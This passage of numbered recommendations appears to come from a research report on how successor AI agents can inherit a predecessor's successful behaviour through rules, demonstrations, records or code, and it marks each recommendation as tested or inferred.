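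2. Give the written rule to fresh agents, and use the swap test to see whether it produces the predecessor's behavior. If it does, the rule may be enough. (The swap test has been used on agents. Using it to choose between forms of inheritance is inferred.)
3. If the rule isn't enough, add demonstrations that show what to do under different conditions. (Tested in people learning complex procedures, but inferred for agents.)
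4. If nobody can say what made an agent successful, pass on its record, with results from several games. (People have improved a wheel and preserved a machine's strategy from records. Using several games to reduce the effect of luck is inferred.)
5. Use code when a program can read everything the decision depends on and conditions are unlikely to change much. Keep the written strategy too, so that someone can check the code against it. (Researchers have run and inspected such programs, but whether code preserves successful behavior better than prose is untested here.)
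6. Let successors compare several predecessors' scores before choosing whom to learn from. Where high earners can harm the group, also test a shared rule without the scores. (Choosing teachers by score is tested in people. The fishing experiment tested a shared rule with and without information about other agents' outcomes, but its results varied by model.)
7. Pass on whatever produced the payoff. If an agent succeeded with a particular program, its successor should receive that program instead of a new one with the same label. (Inferred from how the code experiments handled inheritance.)
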